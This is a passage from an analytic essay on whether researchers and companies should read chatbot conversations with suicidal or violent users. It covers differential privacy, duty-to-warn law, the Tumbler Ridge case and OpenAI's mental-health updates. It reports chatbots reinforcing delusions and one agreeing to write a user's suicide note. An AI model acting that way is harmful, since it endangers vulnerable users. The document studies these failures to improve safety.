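for every set of possible outputs E and every pair of datasets x and x′ that differ by one record. In this case a record is a conversation. ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of a result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions.

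Suppose x includes the man's conversation and x′ is the same collection without it. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, any published result is at most about 1.11 times as likely with his conversation as without it. Even his sister, who knows the whole story, could learn very little from the result about whether he was in the data. The limit rises to about 2.7 times if ε is 1, and to about 148 times if ε is 5, which is a much weaker guarantee.

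Differential privacy works well for simple counts. Suppose 30 conversations in a sample contained a dangerous reply. With ε at 1, the company could add random noise that usually changes the count by no more than three, and publish a figure such as 29 or 32. Researchers would still learn that the problem exists and roughly how common it is.

Finding out what people talk about is much harder. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google Research built Urania, a differentially private system for summarising chatbot conversations. Like Clio, Urania groups similar conversations, but it adds noise when choosing the centres of the groups and counting their members. It then drops groups whose noisy count is too small. A model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then summarises each group from its most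 common keywords, without seeing any conversations.

The researchers tested Urania on the public LMSYS collection and compared its topics with those found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio. Urania found 90.7% of those topics without noise, 72.3% at the weakest privacy setting and 7.8% at the strongest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. The researchers could not tell which topics had disappeared. Rare topics are especially vulnerable because noise can easily hide a small group, so a system strict enough to protect suicidal users might omit them from its results.

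Even the strongest setting gave a fairly weak guarantee. Summed across the steps, ε is about 5 at that setting and about 17 at the weakest, where the formal limit is a factor of roughly 24 million. These are worst-case limits, and the actual leakage may be far smaller. *CLIOPATRA* showed on a local copy of Clio that group summaries made without a formal guarantee can reveal medical facts from one person's artificial chat.

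Urania also protects each conversation separately, but many people in crisis have a long series of them. The formula multiplies ε by the number of conversations a person contributes, so someone with 250 would have practically no guarantee. Liu and colleagues describe protecting a user's whole history as an open problem.

A later Google system partly solves it. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes how the system combines a language model, differential privacy and secure hardware so that no one can inspect individual data. In slides from June 2026, Tandon (2026) gives an ε of 1 per user for the step that discovers categories, and says that neither the analyst nor the people running the system can see the transcripts. This could protect people from curious employees as well as from readers of the results, at least while the system analyses their text. It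 does not remove any original conversations the company has stored elsewhere.

With such a system, a company could count how often its chatbot gives suicidal users a particular kind of bad reply without anyone reading their messages, but it would first have to know what to count. If the chatbot is failing people in a way nobody has thought of, a clinician may have to read some conversations to notice the problem, and differential privacy does not protect users from someone reading the text itself.

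## What researchers and companies owe when a conversation shows danger

The psychologist who reads the man's conversation to grade the chatbot may work out that his sister's wedding is still two weeks away. He wrote that he would kill himself after it, so he is probably alive and someone could still reach him. American law gives the psychologist little guidance. The closest thing to a rule is a duty that courts placed on therapists without considering people in her position.

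### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff, who was then abroad. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. The officers thought he seemed rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her after she came home.

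Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that when therapists determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, they must use reasonable care to protect that person. This might mean warning the potential victim, calling the police or taking some other step.

American law does not normally require people to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The court made an exception because a therapist has a "special relationship" with a patient. The campus officers had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, so they were not held liable for failing to warn her, although they knew about the threat. A company's reviewers may resemble the officers more than the psychologist.

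The law professor Anat Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 US states that require therapists to warn or protect and 17 that permit them to. The other four have no such rule. California therapists can now meet their duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

### Why a researcher's position is different

The psychologist has never met the man, and he does not know she exists. Unlike a therapist who has taken him on as a patient and sees him repeatedly, she cannot ask him anything, including whether he has chosen a method. State laws on the *Tarasoff* duty generally concern a therapist's own patients, so she probably has no such legal duty to him, even if she is a licensed therapist.

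A researcher who has no legal duty to act may still have a moral one. Someone who sees a stranger climb over the railing of a bridge has no special relationship with him, but most people would expect that person to call for help. France and Germany make it a crime to withhold help in certain emergencies, so a researcher reading conversations in Berlin may need legal advice that one in California does not.

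If the man had threatened to kill his manager, the case for a warning would be stronger, because the manager would not have accepted the risk or known about it, and he could protect himself if someone told him. The suicidal man already knows about the danger, so alerting someone else means revealing his secret for his own good, possibly while he is competent to object.

Courts have recognised this difference. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to a psychiatrist who had not told a patient's parents that she might kill herself. Therapists must still take reasonable care with suicidal patients, but they owe that duty because they are treating them. Lior sees reasons to extend the duty to warn to cases of self-harm, with the warning going to the authorities or a relative depending on the person's age and circumstances. The argument is strongest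 for children and for people whose psychosis prevents them from making the decision themselves.

### Four conditions for a duty to act

Whether a reader has a moral duty to act plausibly depends on four conditions. She must have good reason to believe somebody is in serious danger. She, or someone she can contact, must be able to identify the person at risk or the person making the threat. There must still be time to help. And she must be able to do something more likely to help than to make things worse.

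| Condition | Moderator reading live | Clinician reading three-week-old text | Academic with donated logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Fresh text, but little time to judge it | A whole conversation, but nothing about what happened next | Often months of messages, sometimes with the donor's own account |
| Identifiability | Usually an account | Only with the company's help | The donor, if the project kept contact details |
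| Time left | Minutes to days | Only if the danger continues or still lies ahead | Often none for the events in the log, though the donor may still be unwell |
| Useful action | Offering a crisis line, alerting a nominated contact or, in some cases, calling emergency services | Passing the case to someone who can trace the account | Contacting the donor |

The moderator has the strongest duty because all four conditions can hold at once. Knowledge of the danger is usually the least certain condition, since the user might be writing a novel and classifiers often flag conversations wrongly. Given that uncertainty, the moderator should read the surrounding messages quickly rather than wait.

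The clinician may still have time to help. Many suicidal crises pass within hours or days, but some plans have a date, and the man's depends on a wedding, so she has to check when it will happen. If she is working on text that meets HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard, the company has removed everything except the year from each date, and she can't tell who needs help or whether there is still time to give it.

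If the wedding was two weeks ago, she still has a reason to pass the case on, because the man may have survived and still be at risk. But sending police to his door based on a five-week-old message would be hard to defend. Someone at the company could first check whether he has used the account since.

Academic researchers are in the best position to ask whether the danger has passed, because they can follow up with donors who gave contact details and agreed to be contacted. In the Stanford-led study, for example, a man wanted to kill people at an AI company, and a researcher who read his message months later would need to know whether he still wanted to. If a relative donated the log after a suicide, it is too late to help the user, but the log might still reveal a threat to someone who is alive.

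A company cannot excuse itself by deliberately making one of the conditions fail. Protecting users is a good reason to remove account names, even though staff then don't know who the users are. But a company that removes names so that nobody will have to respond to a suicide plan is responsible for the user not getting help.

### How a separate key-holder can restore an identity

Medical researchers partly solve this problem with what they sometimes call an honest broker: a person or office, separate from the research team, that holds the link between coded records and real identities.

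The company could give the man's conversation a random code and store the matching account number where only the key-holder can see it. After reading the text and finding the plan, the psychologist would send the key-holder the code with a short explanation. A clinician who works with the key-holder would then look at the account, check for later messages and decide whether to contact the man, without the psychologist ever learning his name.

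The key-holder has to be available whenever the researchers are reading, including on weekends if they work then. The user's account may contain nothing more useful than an email address, and someone who used the chatbot without logging in may have no account.

A thief who got both the key and the coded text could identify everyone in the study, and a court could order the company to hand over both. The company might also use the key for another purpose, such as finding out which of its employees had written about their manager. Requiring two people to approve each use of the key and destroying it on a fixed date would reduce these risks.

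An intermediary can fill the same role for donated logs. The Human Line Project had identifying details removed from the logs it supplied before the Stanford-led team saw them, so it could in principle pass on a concern without telling the researchers who the donor was. A researcher who sees only aggregate results, such as that several hundred people planned to die after a family event, cannot warn anyone, though she can tell the company to change how its chatbot responds to such users.

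### The Tumbler Ridge account

A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, made the consequences of not acting a public issue. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, injured dozens more and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's actions in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. OpenAI's software detected the user's account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. In June 2025 the company banned the account but did not refer it to the police. O'Leary wrote that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral.

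After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. OpenAI gave that account to the police.

OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referring accounts by the time of the letter. Reviewers now consider that someone may be about to commit violence even without having mentioned a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O’Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks on the software's thresholds.

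This is an important admission about the criteria, but it does not prove that the reviewers were careless under the old ones. In the letter, O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago" but did not mention reviewing accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. When a company changes its criteria for danger, some of the people it previously decided not to report may still be dangerous.

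The ban may have had a drawback. It stopped the shooter from using that account, but it also meant OpenAI would see nothing more from her there. A company that thinks someone is dangerous enough to ban should at least consider whether anyone else will be watching that person.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families of people killed or injured filed seven lawsuits in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April 2026. According to Michigan Public (2026), they accuse OpenAI of negligence for not reporting an account it had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", and of supplying a dangerously defective product. Edelson (2026), a law firm that sues AI companies, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly apologised the week before.

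Thirty more complaints followed on 2 September from people who were present at the shooting, including students. Bond (2026) reported for NPR, in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that these complaints accuse executives of putting the company's public image ahead of public safety. In a statement quoted by MobileSyrup, Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, said it was "completely untrue" that political or public relations factors were at play.

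British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September. Its central allegation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, is that staff recommended telling the police and the company's leaders refused. The province also asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

Internal messages could show whether leaders overruled their staff, but nobody can be certain what the police would have done if called in June 2025, or whether the call would have made any difference in February 2026.

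OpenAI has admitted that it reviewed and banned the account and did not tell the police, but it disputes that this makes it liable. In September its lawyers argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI argued in a further motion on 7 December that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. It added that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and it accused the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively.

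The legal argument has some force, because *Tarasoff* rests on a therapist's relationship with a patient and an identifiable victim, and nobody has established that OpenAI had either. But the refusal figures may help the plaintiffs as much as the company. If a chatbot refused a user 1,800 times and urged her to get help 500 times, the company had many chances to notice her, although the total may include the second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack.

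A few days before the motion, a federal judge refused to keep the shooter's conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. The public may therefore be able to judge some of these claims from the text. People she wrote about may also appear in it.

### OpenAI's referrals to the police

OpenAI wrote in its 30 October 2026 post, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, that it "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the post gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter. OpenAI has more than a billion users, so it referred roughly one in every five million of them in those three months. That suggests a high threshold, but the number alone is not enough to judge whether the threshold is right.

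OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, followed up one of those reports, about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

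The man spent 54 days in custody before a court released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell whether he had raised an idea himself or was answering a suggestion from the chatbot. Because a chatbot can encourage a delusion, a referral should include the whole exchange.

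The dates also show that this case cannot be one of the 200. If the man spent the 54 days before 13 August in custody, the police arrested him around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began. Reporting him may well have prevented a murder, but the case provides no evidence about how the third-quarter referrals turned out.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. The most useful figures would be how many referrals the police considered credible, how many led to an arrest or medical help, and how many turned out to be mistakes. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to any particular measure.

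The police can also ask OpenAI for user data. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows it to disclose data without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in only one case, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*.

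### How companies respond to self-harm

Companies rely mainly on the chatbot to respond to suicidal users. ChatGPT gives the number of a local crisis line, encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help. The user decides whether to act on this advice, so it does almost no harm when the software mistakes, for example, a novelist writing about suicide for someone at risk.

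Adults who use ChatGPT can nominate a trusted contact to be alerted. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an email, text message or notification when software and human reviewers detect possible acute distress. OpenAI says it tells parents only what they need to keep the child safe and does not show them the conversation. In August 2026 it said it would add alerts about eating disorders, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that since July OpenAI has also told parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

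Letting users name a trusted contact is a good idea because they can choose the person while they are well. But the adults who most need a contact may have nobody to name. Parental alerts cover more of the people at risk, but the child doesn't choose who receives them, and an alert about self-harm could go to the parent who is hurting her.

Emergency services are the last resort. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. That September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, made an exception for suicidal teenagers, writing that the company would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm if it could not reach the teenager's parents.

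A lawsuit against Google tests what a company owes when it does none of this. Jonathan Gavalas died by suicide after what his father describes as a romantic relationship with Google's Gemini chatbot. According to the complaint, which Lior summarises, Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and the company never restricted it. No court has yet decided whether that is true or whether Google had a duty to do more. If it is true, some of the flags came long before it was too late to help, and a person could have read the conversation without calling anyone.

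### The harm that welfare checks and false alarms can do

Sending the police to check on someone can save a life, but the visit itself can turn deadly. In June 2020, police in Edmundston, New Brunswick, went to check on Chantel Moore, 26, because someone was worried about her. An officer who said she had come at him with a knife shot and killed her. In the United States, *The Washington Post* has found that about a fifth of the people police shot dead had a known mental illness. Most of those encounters were not welfare checks, so the figure does not measure the risk of a single visit, but it is a good reason not to assume a visit is harmless.

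What happens after the visit matters too. In *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy studied people whom doctors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had evaluated for involuntary hospitalisation. Some doctors hospitalised people much more readily than others, and which doctor a person saw was close to random, so the researchers could estimate the effect on people whom some doctors would have hospitalised and others would not. For these people, hospitalisation more than doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months.

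That finding does not apply to people any doctor would hospitalise. But someone a company reports on the basis of text alone is quite likely to be a borderline case, so the result suggests that a false alarm may do more harm than wasting an hour of a police officer's time.

Crisis lines offer some evidence for gentler methods. Gould and colleagues (2016) examined 491 calls to the main US suicide line from people at imminent risk. Counsellors got callers to help keep themselves safe in about three-quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter. Getting that cooperation requires talking to the person, which a researcher reading an old log can't do, so she should pass the case to someone who can.

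### Whether the law should require companies to report

Lior argues for a narrow duty on AI companies, covering conversations that automated systems have flagged as potentially dangerous. She thinks this duty may be easier to justify for chatbot companies than for therapists, because the companies have weaker confidentiality obligations. This is the least persuasive part of her argument, because users may be confiding in a chatbot even if they have few legal protections, and most of the people Tran and colleagues surveyed considered chatbot conversations sensitive.

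The better argument for a legal duty to refer is that voluntary referral leaves a decision about other people's lives to a company with its own interests. The company may fear bad publicity from admitting that a dangerous person used its product. A worried employee could also cite a legal duty to an executive who disagrees.

Reviewers have to predict violence, which even trained therapists do badly, and they have to do so without meeting the person. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and one in a million is planning an attack. A review system that catches 90% of the 1,000 attackers and wrongly reports one in 100,000 of the other users would send the police 900 real cases and about 10,000 mistaken ones. Officers would have to investigate about 12 people for each attacker they found.

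A badly designed duty would make this worse. If a company can lose a lawsuit for failing to report but faces no penalty for reporting an innocent person, it will report whenever it is in doubt. US law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Reviewers can often recognise that material on sight, but violent intent is much harder to recognise, and police could not properly investigate anywhere near that many ambiguous threats.

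People may also stop confiding. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* warned that the duty would keep violent patients out of treatment and so increase violence. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states before and after they adopted duty-to-warn laws and estimated that mandatory ones increased homicides by 5%. Many other things affect a state's homicide rate, so the estimate is uncertain. Chatbots also differ from therapists. If a chatbot was not helping a violent user, losing that user's confidence does little harm. The loss could be much greater for suicidal users who have told nobody else.

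There is also a risk that companies will stop reviewing conversations. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases rely on the fact that OpenAI's staff had read the conversations, and they would have had much less evidence against a company that never reviewed any. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate blindness, but a company can gradually review less without saying that it would rather not know. Researchers would be affected early, since a cautious lawyer might stop clinicians from reading old crisis conversations before stopping anything that makes money.

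A narrow duty to report could withstand most of these objections. A company would have to give the police the whole exchange once a trained reviewer had concluded that someone posed a credible and imminent threat to another person's life. The law would protect companies that report in good faith, penalise reckless reports and set a minimum standard for detection, so that companies could not avoid the duty by not looking for threats. Lawmakers would have to write the detection standard carefully, because US courts may treat a company as a government agent if the government compels it to search private messages.

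The duty should not extend to reporting suicidal adults to the police. OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT has more than a million such users a week, and police visits to even a small fraction of them would do a lot of harm. Requiring companies to offer crisis support, alert the contacts users have nominated, and publish their results would be more useful.

### What a study protocol should settle in advance

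Researchers should have a policy for responding to a suicide plan before they find one. In the earlier example, a company pays six clinicians to grade 2,000 flagged conversations. If each reads 20 a day, the work takes about 17 working days, so a plan that was three weeks old at the start could be more than six weeks old when someone reads it. Before the grading begins, software should pick out conversations that mention a future date or a continuing danger, and a moderator should read those on the first day.

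The protocol should then define, with examples, what a clinician has to pass on. A user who writes "I've wanted to die for years" may not require a call, but one who has chosen a method and a date next week does. Clinicians will disagree about cases in between, just as OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about which responses were good. Passing a case to the key-holder does far less harm than calling the police, so one worried reader should be enough for that step. A second clinician should have to agree before the company tells anyone outside it.

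Someone has to be on duty to receive these cases, with a time limit for responding and an agreed order of responses. For the man, the company could start with a message in the app offering support and a way to reach a counsellor. The notification on his locked screen should not mention suicide, because his sister might see it. If he has nominated a contact, the company could alert them next. An ambulance, or a mental health crisis team where one exists, would generally be better than the police.

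Threats to other people and danger to children need separate instructions. Some US states require every adult to report suspected child abuse, so a clinician who reads that a parent is hurting a 14-year-old may have a legal duty to report it, even though she has none towards the man. The team needs to find out in advance which state's law applies, since the clinician, the company and the child may be in different places.

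A university team that relies on the Common Rule exemption for researchers who record nothing identifying cannot contact the people in the data. The company would have to make any contact, and the researchers should get the company's written agreement to do this before they read any conversations.

A team that can't arrange any of this could study older conversations, since few of the plans users describe in them would still be in the future. This would be legitimate as long as someone reviewed those conversations for danger when they were new. But the chatbot will have changed since then, so the findings may describe faults that the company has already corrected.

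The team should also record how often it passed a case on, what the company did and, if known, how each case ended. Studies rarely report this. If more did, later teams could roughly estimate how many people to have on duty.

### Legal protection for researchers

Laws that require therapists or others to report a danger often protect them from being sued for doing so. A researcher with no legal duty to report may not have this protection if she does. If she calls the police about the man and an officer injures him, he might sue her, the company or both. A contract in which the company agrees to defend researchers who follow the protocol would help, and an academic should ask for one before starting.

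Certificates of Confidentiality, which keep identifiable research data out of American courts, can make it harder for researchers to warn others of danger. Since Congress strengthened them in 2016, they have also barred researchers from voluntarily giving such data to people outside the study. The exceptions include disclosures that the person has consented to or that another law requires. If a researcher reads a credible threat in a state that permits but does not require a warning, the certificate may therefore forbid them from reporting it to the police.

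For donated logs, researchers can settle the question of disclosure through consent. They can use the consent form to tell donors that they will break confidentiality if they believe someone's life is in danger, and to ask whom each donor would like them to call. When a company supplies conversations without asking its users, the research team has to agree with its ethics board and lawyers on what it may disclose, and must do so before the first clinician logs in.

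## Whether the safety benefit justifies routine access

A research team's precautions with the man's conversation are worthwhile only if reading it makes chatbots safer for later users. The fullest public account of what a company has gained from studying such conversations covers OpenAI's October 2025 work, which changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

### What OpenAI achieved in 2025

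OpenAI first wrote what it calls taxonomies, detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like and which replies are good or bad. They covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, meaning attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a person's relationships, duties or well-being. Outside experts reviewed the definitions.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment, the same share that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. The shares were lower when it counted messages instead of users. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users fell into more than one group, and OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

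OpenAI reported results from live traffic, constructed tests, and ratings by some of the more than 170 clinicians who had helped with the update.

| Area | Fall in undesired responses in live traffic | Fall according to clinicians | Acceptable replies on constructed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% before, 91% after |
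| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% before, 97% after |

OpenAI reported the 65% to 80% fall after comparing the October update with the August version of GPT-5 on live traffic. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations and saw smaller improvements. They disagreed among themselves about roughly a quarter of the replies, so another panel might have reached somewhat different figures.

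The figures from live traffic are the closest to what users experienced, but they show only relative change, and OpenAI did not publish the share of replies that fell short before the update. If 10% of the 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning had been getting a poor reply, a 65% fall would spare about 78,000 of them a poor reply each week, compared with about 7,800 if the share was 1%.

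The constructed tests probably exaggerate the progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built them around cases its existing models handled badly, so the old model was bound to score poorly. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, show how large this effect can be. They took passages from donated logs in which a chatbot had behaved badly and had various models answer the same messages. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it showed delusion-related behaviour in 50.3% of its new replies, compared with 86.2% in the originals. The rate fell without any improvement to the model because the researchers had selected passages where it did badly. The original chats may also have used memory or settings that the test lacked.

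Selection is unlikely to explain the whole jump from 27% to 92%. But the addendum's older self-harm tests show smaller gains. The share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% in tests about suicidal intent, and from 80.5% to 89.0% in tests about self-harm instructions. The updated model still failed 11% of the difficult tests about instructions.

These figures do not measure what happened to users afterwards. OpenAI did not report deaths, suicide attempts or recoveries, or whether anyone called the helpline that ChatGPT recommended. A user could still die by suicide after receiving a reply that every clinician approved of. OpenAI could ask consenting users how they are some weeks later, or release an update in different regions at different times and compare hospital figures.

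The results also don't show how much the real conversations contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, and the clinicians' ideal replies might have produced much of the improvement without anyone reading a user's log. The company did not report results for a model improved without real conversations. Its work is good evidence that expert advice and careful measurement can improve a chatbot's replies, but weaker evidence that staff need to read suicidal users' conversations.

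### What later tests found

The improvement was not consistent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published two weeks later, reports that one new model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the constructed mental health tests but slightly better in live traffic. The other did worse on the tests of emotional reliance but better in live traffic. Most of the live measurements had wide error bars, because bad replies are rare and OpenAI had given the new models to relatively few users.

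These disagreements are a reason to keep measuring live traffic. The constructed tests mostly use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, so they measure something close to the worst case. A company that relied only on these tests could miss a change in ordinary conversations.

Independent tests suggest that newer models respond much better to vulnerable users. In Transluce's simulated conversations, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania about 2% to 36% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Models from several companies improved, so OpenAI's use of its own users' conversations cannot explain all the progress.

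The remaining failures tended to occur when a user asked for help with a task, such as a story about suicide or a farewell note. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study* (2026) that models are poor at noticing distress in these requests and help anyway. Transluce found this failure without using a real conversation, though Sophie Rottenberg's family also found it in her log, where ChatGPT eventually agreed to write her suicide note.

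Better replies also do not guarantee that the rest of a safety system works. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that alerts about suicidal teenagers did not reach their parents. A company could study thousands of conversations and correct the chatbot's wording without fixing a fault like this.

### What researchers can learn without real logs

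Clinicians can write the user's side of a conversation themselves. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 such conversations for *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), along with weighted lists of what a good reply should contain. Of the 25 models tested, the median met 71.4% of the weighted criteria and the best met 88.4%, while the clinicians' own reference answers met 98.7%.

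The researchers read no user logs for this study. Their most useful finding was that chatbots often recognise a crisis but do too little about it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the danger, it missed at least one recommended step, such as naming a specific crisis service. Most of these replies still offered some route to human help. One model returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations, far more often when users were agitated than when they were planning suicide.

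Almost all the longer conversations in DistressBench have only three user messages, which stay the same whatever the chatbot says. The conversations are in English and assume American crisis services. Rein and colleagues do not claim that a higher score means less harm in real life. Clinicians can also write only about kinds of crisis they know or can imagine.

Three messages are too few to show how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The team published passages of up to 20 messages after software and eight team members removed identifying details. It could not reliably de-identify the longer versions and kept them private. The long conversations that other researchers most need can therefore be the hardest to share safely.

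Donated logs also have limits as tests. The passages came from only 18 people. A person who has since died or recovered cannot respond to the new reply, so the test can assess only individual replies, not how the conversation would have continued. Moore and colleagues warn that a good score is not evidence that a model is clinically safe.

Simulated users, which are models playing a person in crisis, can respond to a chatbot without anyone in danger having to take part. Transluce used 157 of them in more than 50,000 conversations and could present the same simulated person to each chatbot, which is impossible with real people.

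Simulated users are difficult to make realistic. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how suicidal the simulated users seemed, and their ratings matched the intended level 71.6% of the time. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, they saw less risk than the designers had intended. A chatbot that fails to react to such a user may be responding sensibly, because the simulation didn't convey the intended risk.

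Research on ordinary tasks suggests a similar problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were too polite and volunteered too much information. Chatbots completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also warns that simulations can make chatbots look better than they are. Neither study concerned mental health, but a suicidal person who hints, lies or gives up halfway is probably harder to simulate than an impatient customer.

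Transluce used information about real conversations to create its simulated users. Its method therefore reduces the need for real logs but doesn't remove it, because simulating people in crisis requires knowing how they write.

### What reading real conversations adds

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) checked 20,000 conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. The users had opted in to research, and New York University's medical school IRB approved the study. A model picked out 800 conversations that might involve suicide or self-harm. Psychologists then read the 343 that Ash's separate safety classifier had missed, about 1.7% of the whole sample.

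They found real signs of risk in 80 of them. Ash had already given crisis resources in 77 of these and failed to in the other three, which all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. One user had invented a code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but Ash interpreted them correctly and offered help. A clinician writing test conversations would probably not have thought of such a code.

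Publishing a discovery such as the code also risks exposing users. The paper explains what some of the colours meant and quotes another user's message about wanting to cut themselves. A friend who knew the code could recognise its author, even though the researchers had de-identified the transcripts.

Stamatis and colleagues conclude that published tests can misjudge how a chatbot performs in real use, because Ash failed up to 11.27% of suicide and self-harm tests but only three of 20,000 real conversations. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the tests used prompts meant to provoke failures and left out the model's safety classifier, while the study of real conversations covered the whole system and counted only missing crisis resources as failures. Nobody read the 19,200 conversations that the first screening model did not flag, so the true number of failures may be higher.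 Four of the six authors worked for Slingshot.

Even so, the study supports a limited role for real logs. Researchers need some to discover failures that nobody has imagined and to check whether tests resemble real crises. Once they know about a failure, they can usually write a test to measure it instead of continuing to read people's conversations.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how many conversations that takes. If a failure occurs in a proportion p of crisis conversations, the number n that clinicians must read for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

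n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a failure that occurs in 1% of crisis conversations, n is about 300. With the classifier in the earlier example, only 12% of flagged conversations were real crises, so clinicians would have to open about 2,500 to find 300 real crises. For a failure that occurs in 0.1% of crisis conversations, they would have to open about 25,000 to find the 3,000 they need.

The calculation assumes that the sample represents all crisis conversations, which it will not if the classifier misses a particular kind of person. Still, it suggests that reading a few thousand conversations for a defined, temporary study would reveal most of the common failures. Standing access to every flagged conversation would reveal rarer ones, but the intrusion on privacy needed to find each one would grow rapidly. Software can do some of that searching instead, because a clinician who finds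 one example can describe it and have a program look for others.

### What access costs

In 2020 a hacker who had stolen patient records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, threatened to publish tens of thousands of them and demanded money from the patients themselves. Stolen logs of crisis conversations would be just as useful for blackmail if they included account details.

Chatbot companies store these logs whether or not anyone studies them, so researchers are responsible only for the risk they add. That risk comes from extra copies, more people with access, and files that gather the most painful conversations in one place. A study that samples 300 conversations on a secure server adds much less risk than a permanent archive open to every safety team.

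*Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media*, a review of health research, notes that researchers have to foresee harms before they publish, when those harms are often not apparent. This is a reason to start with a small study and look for problems before expanding it.

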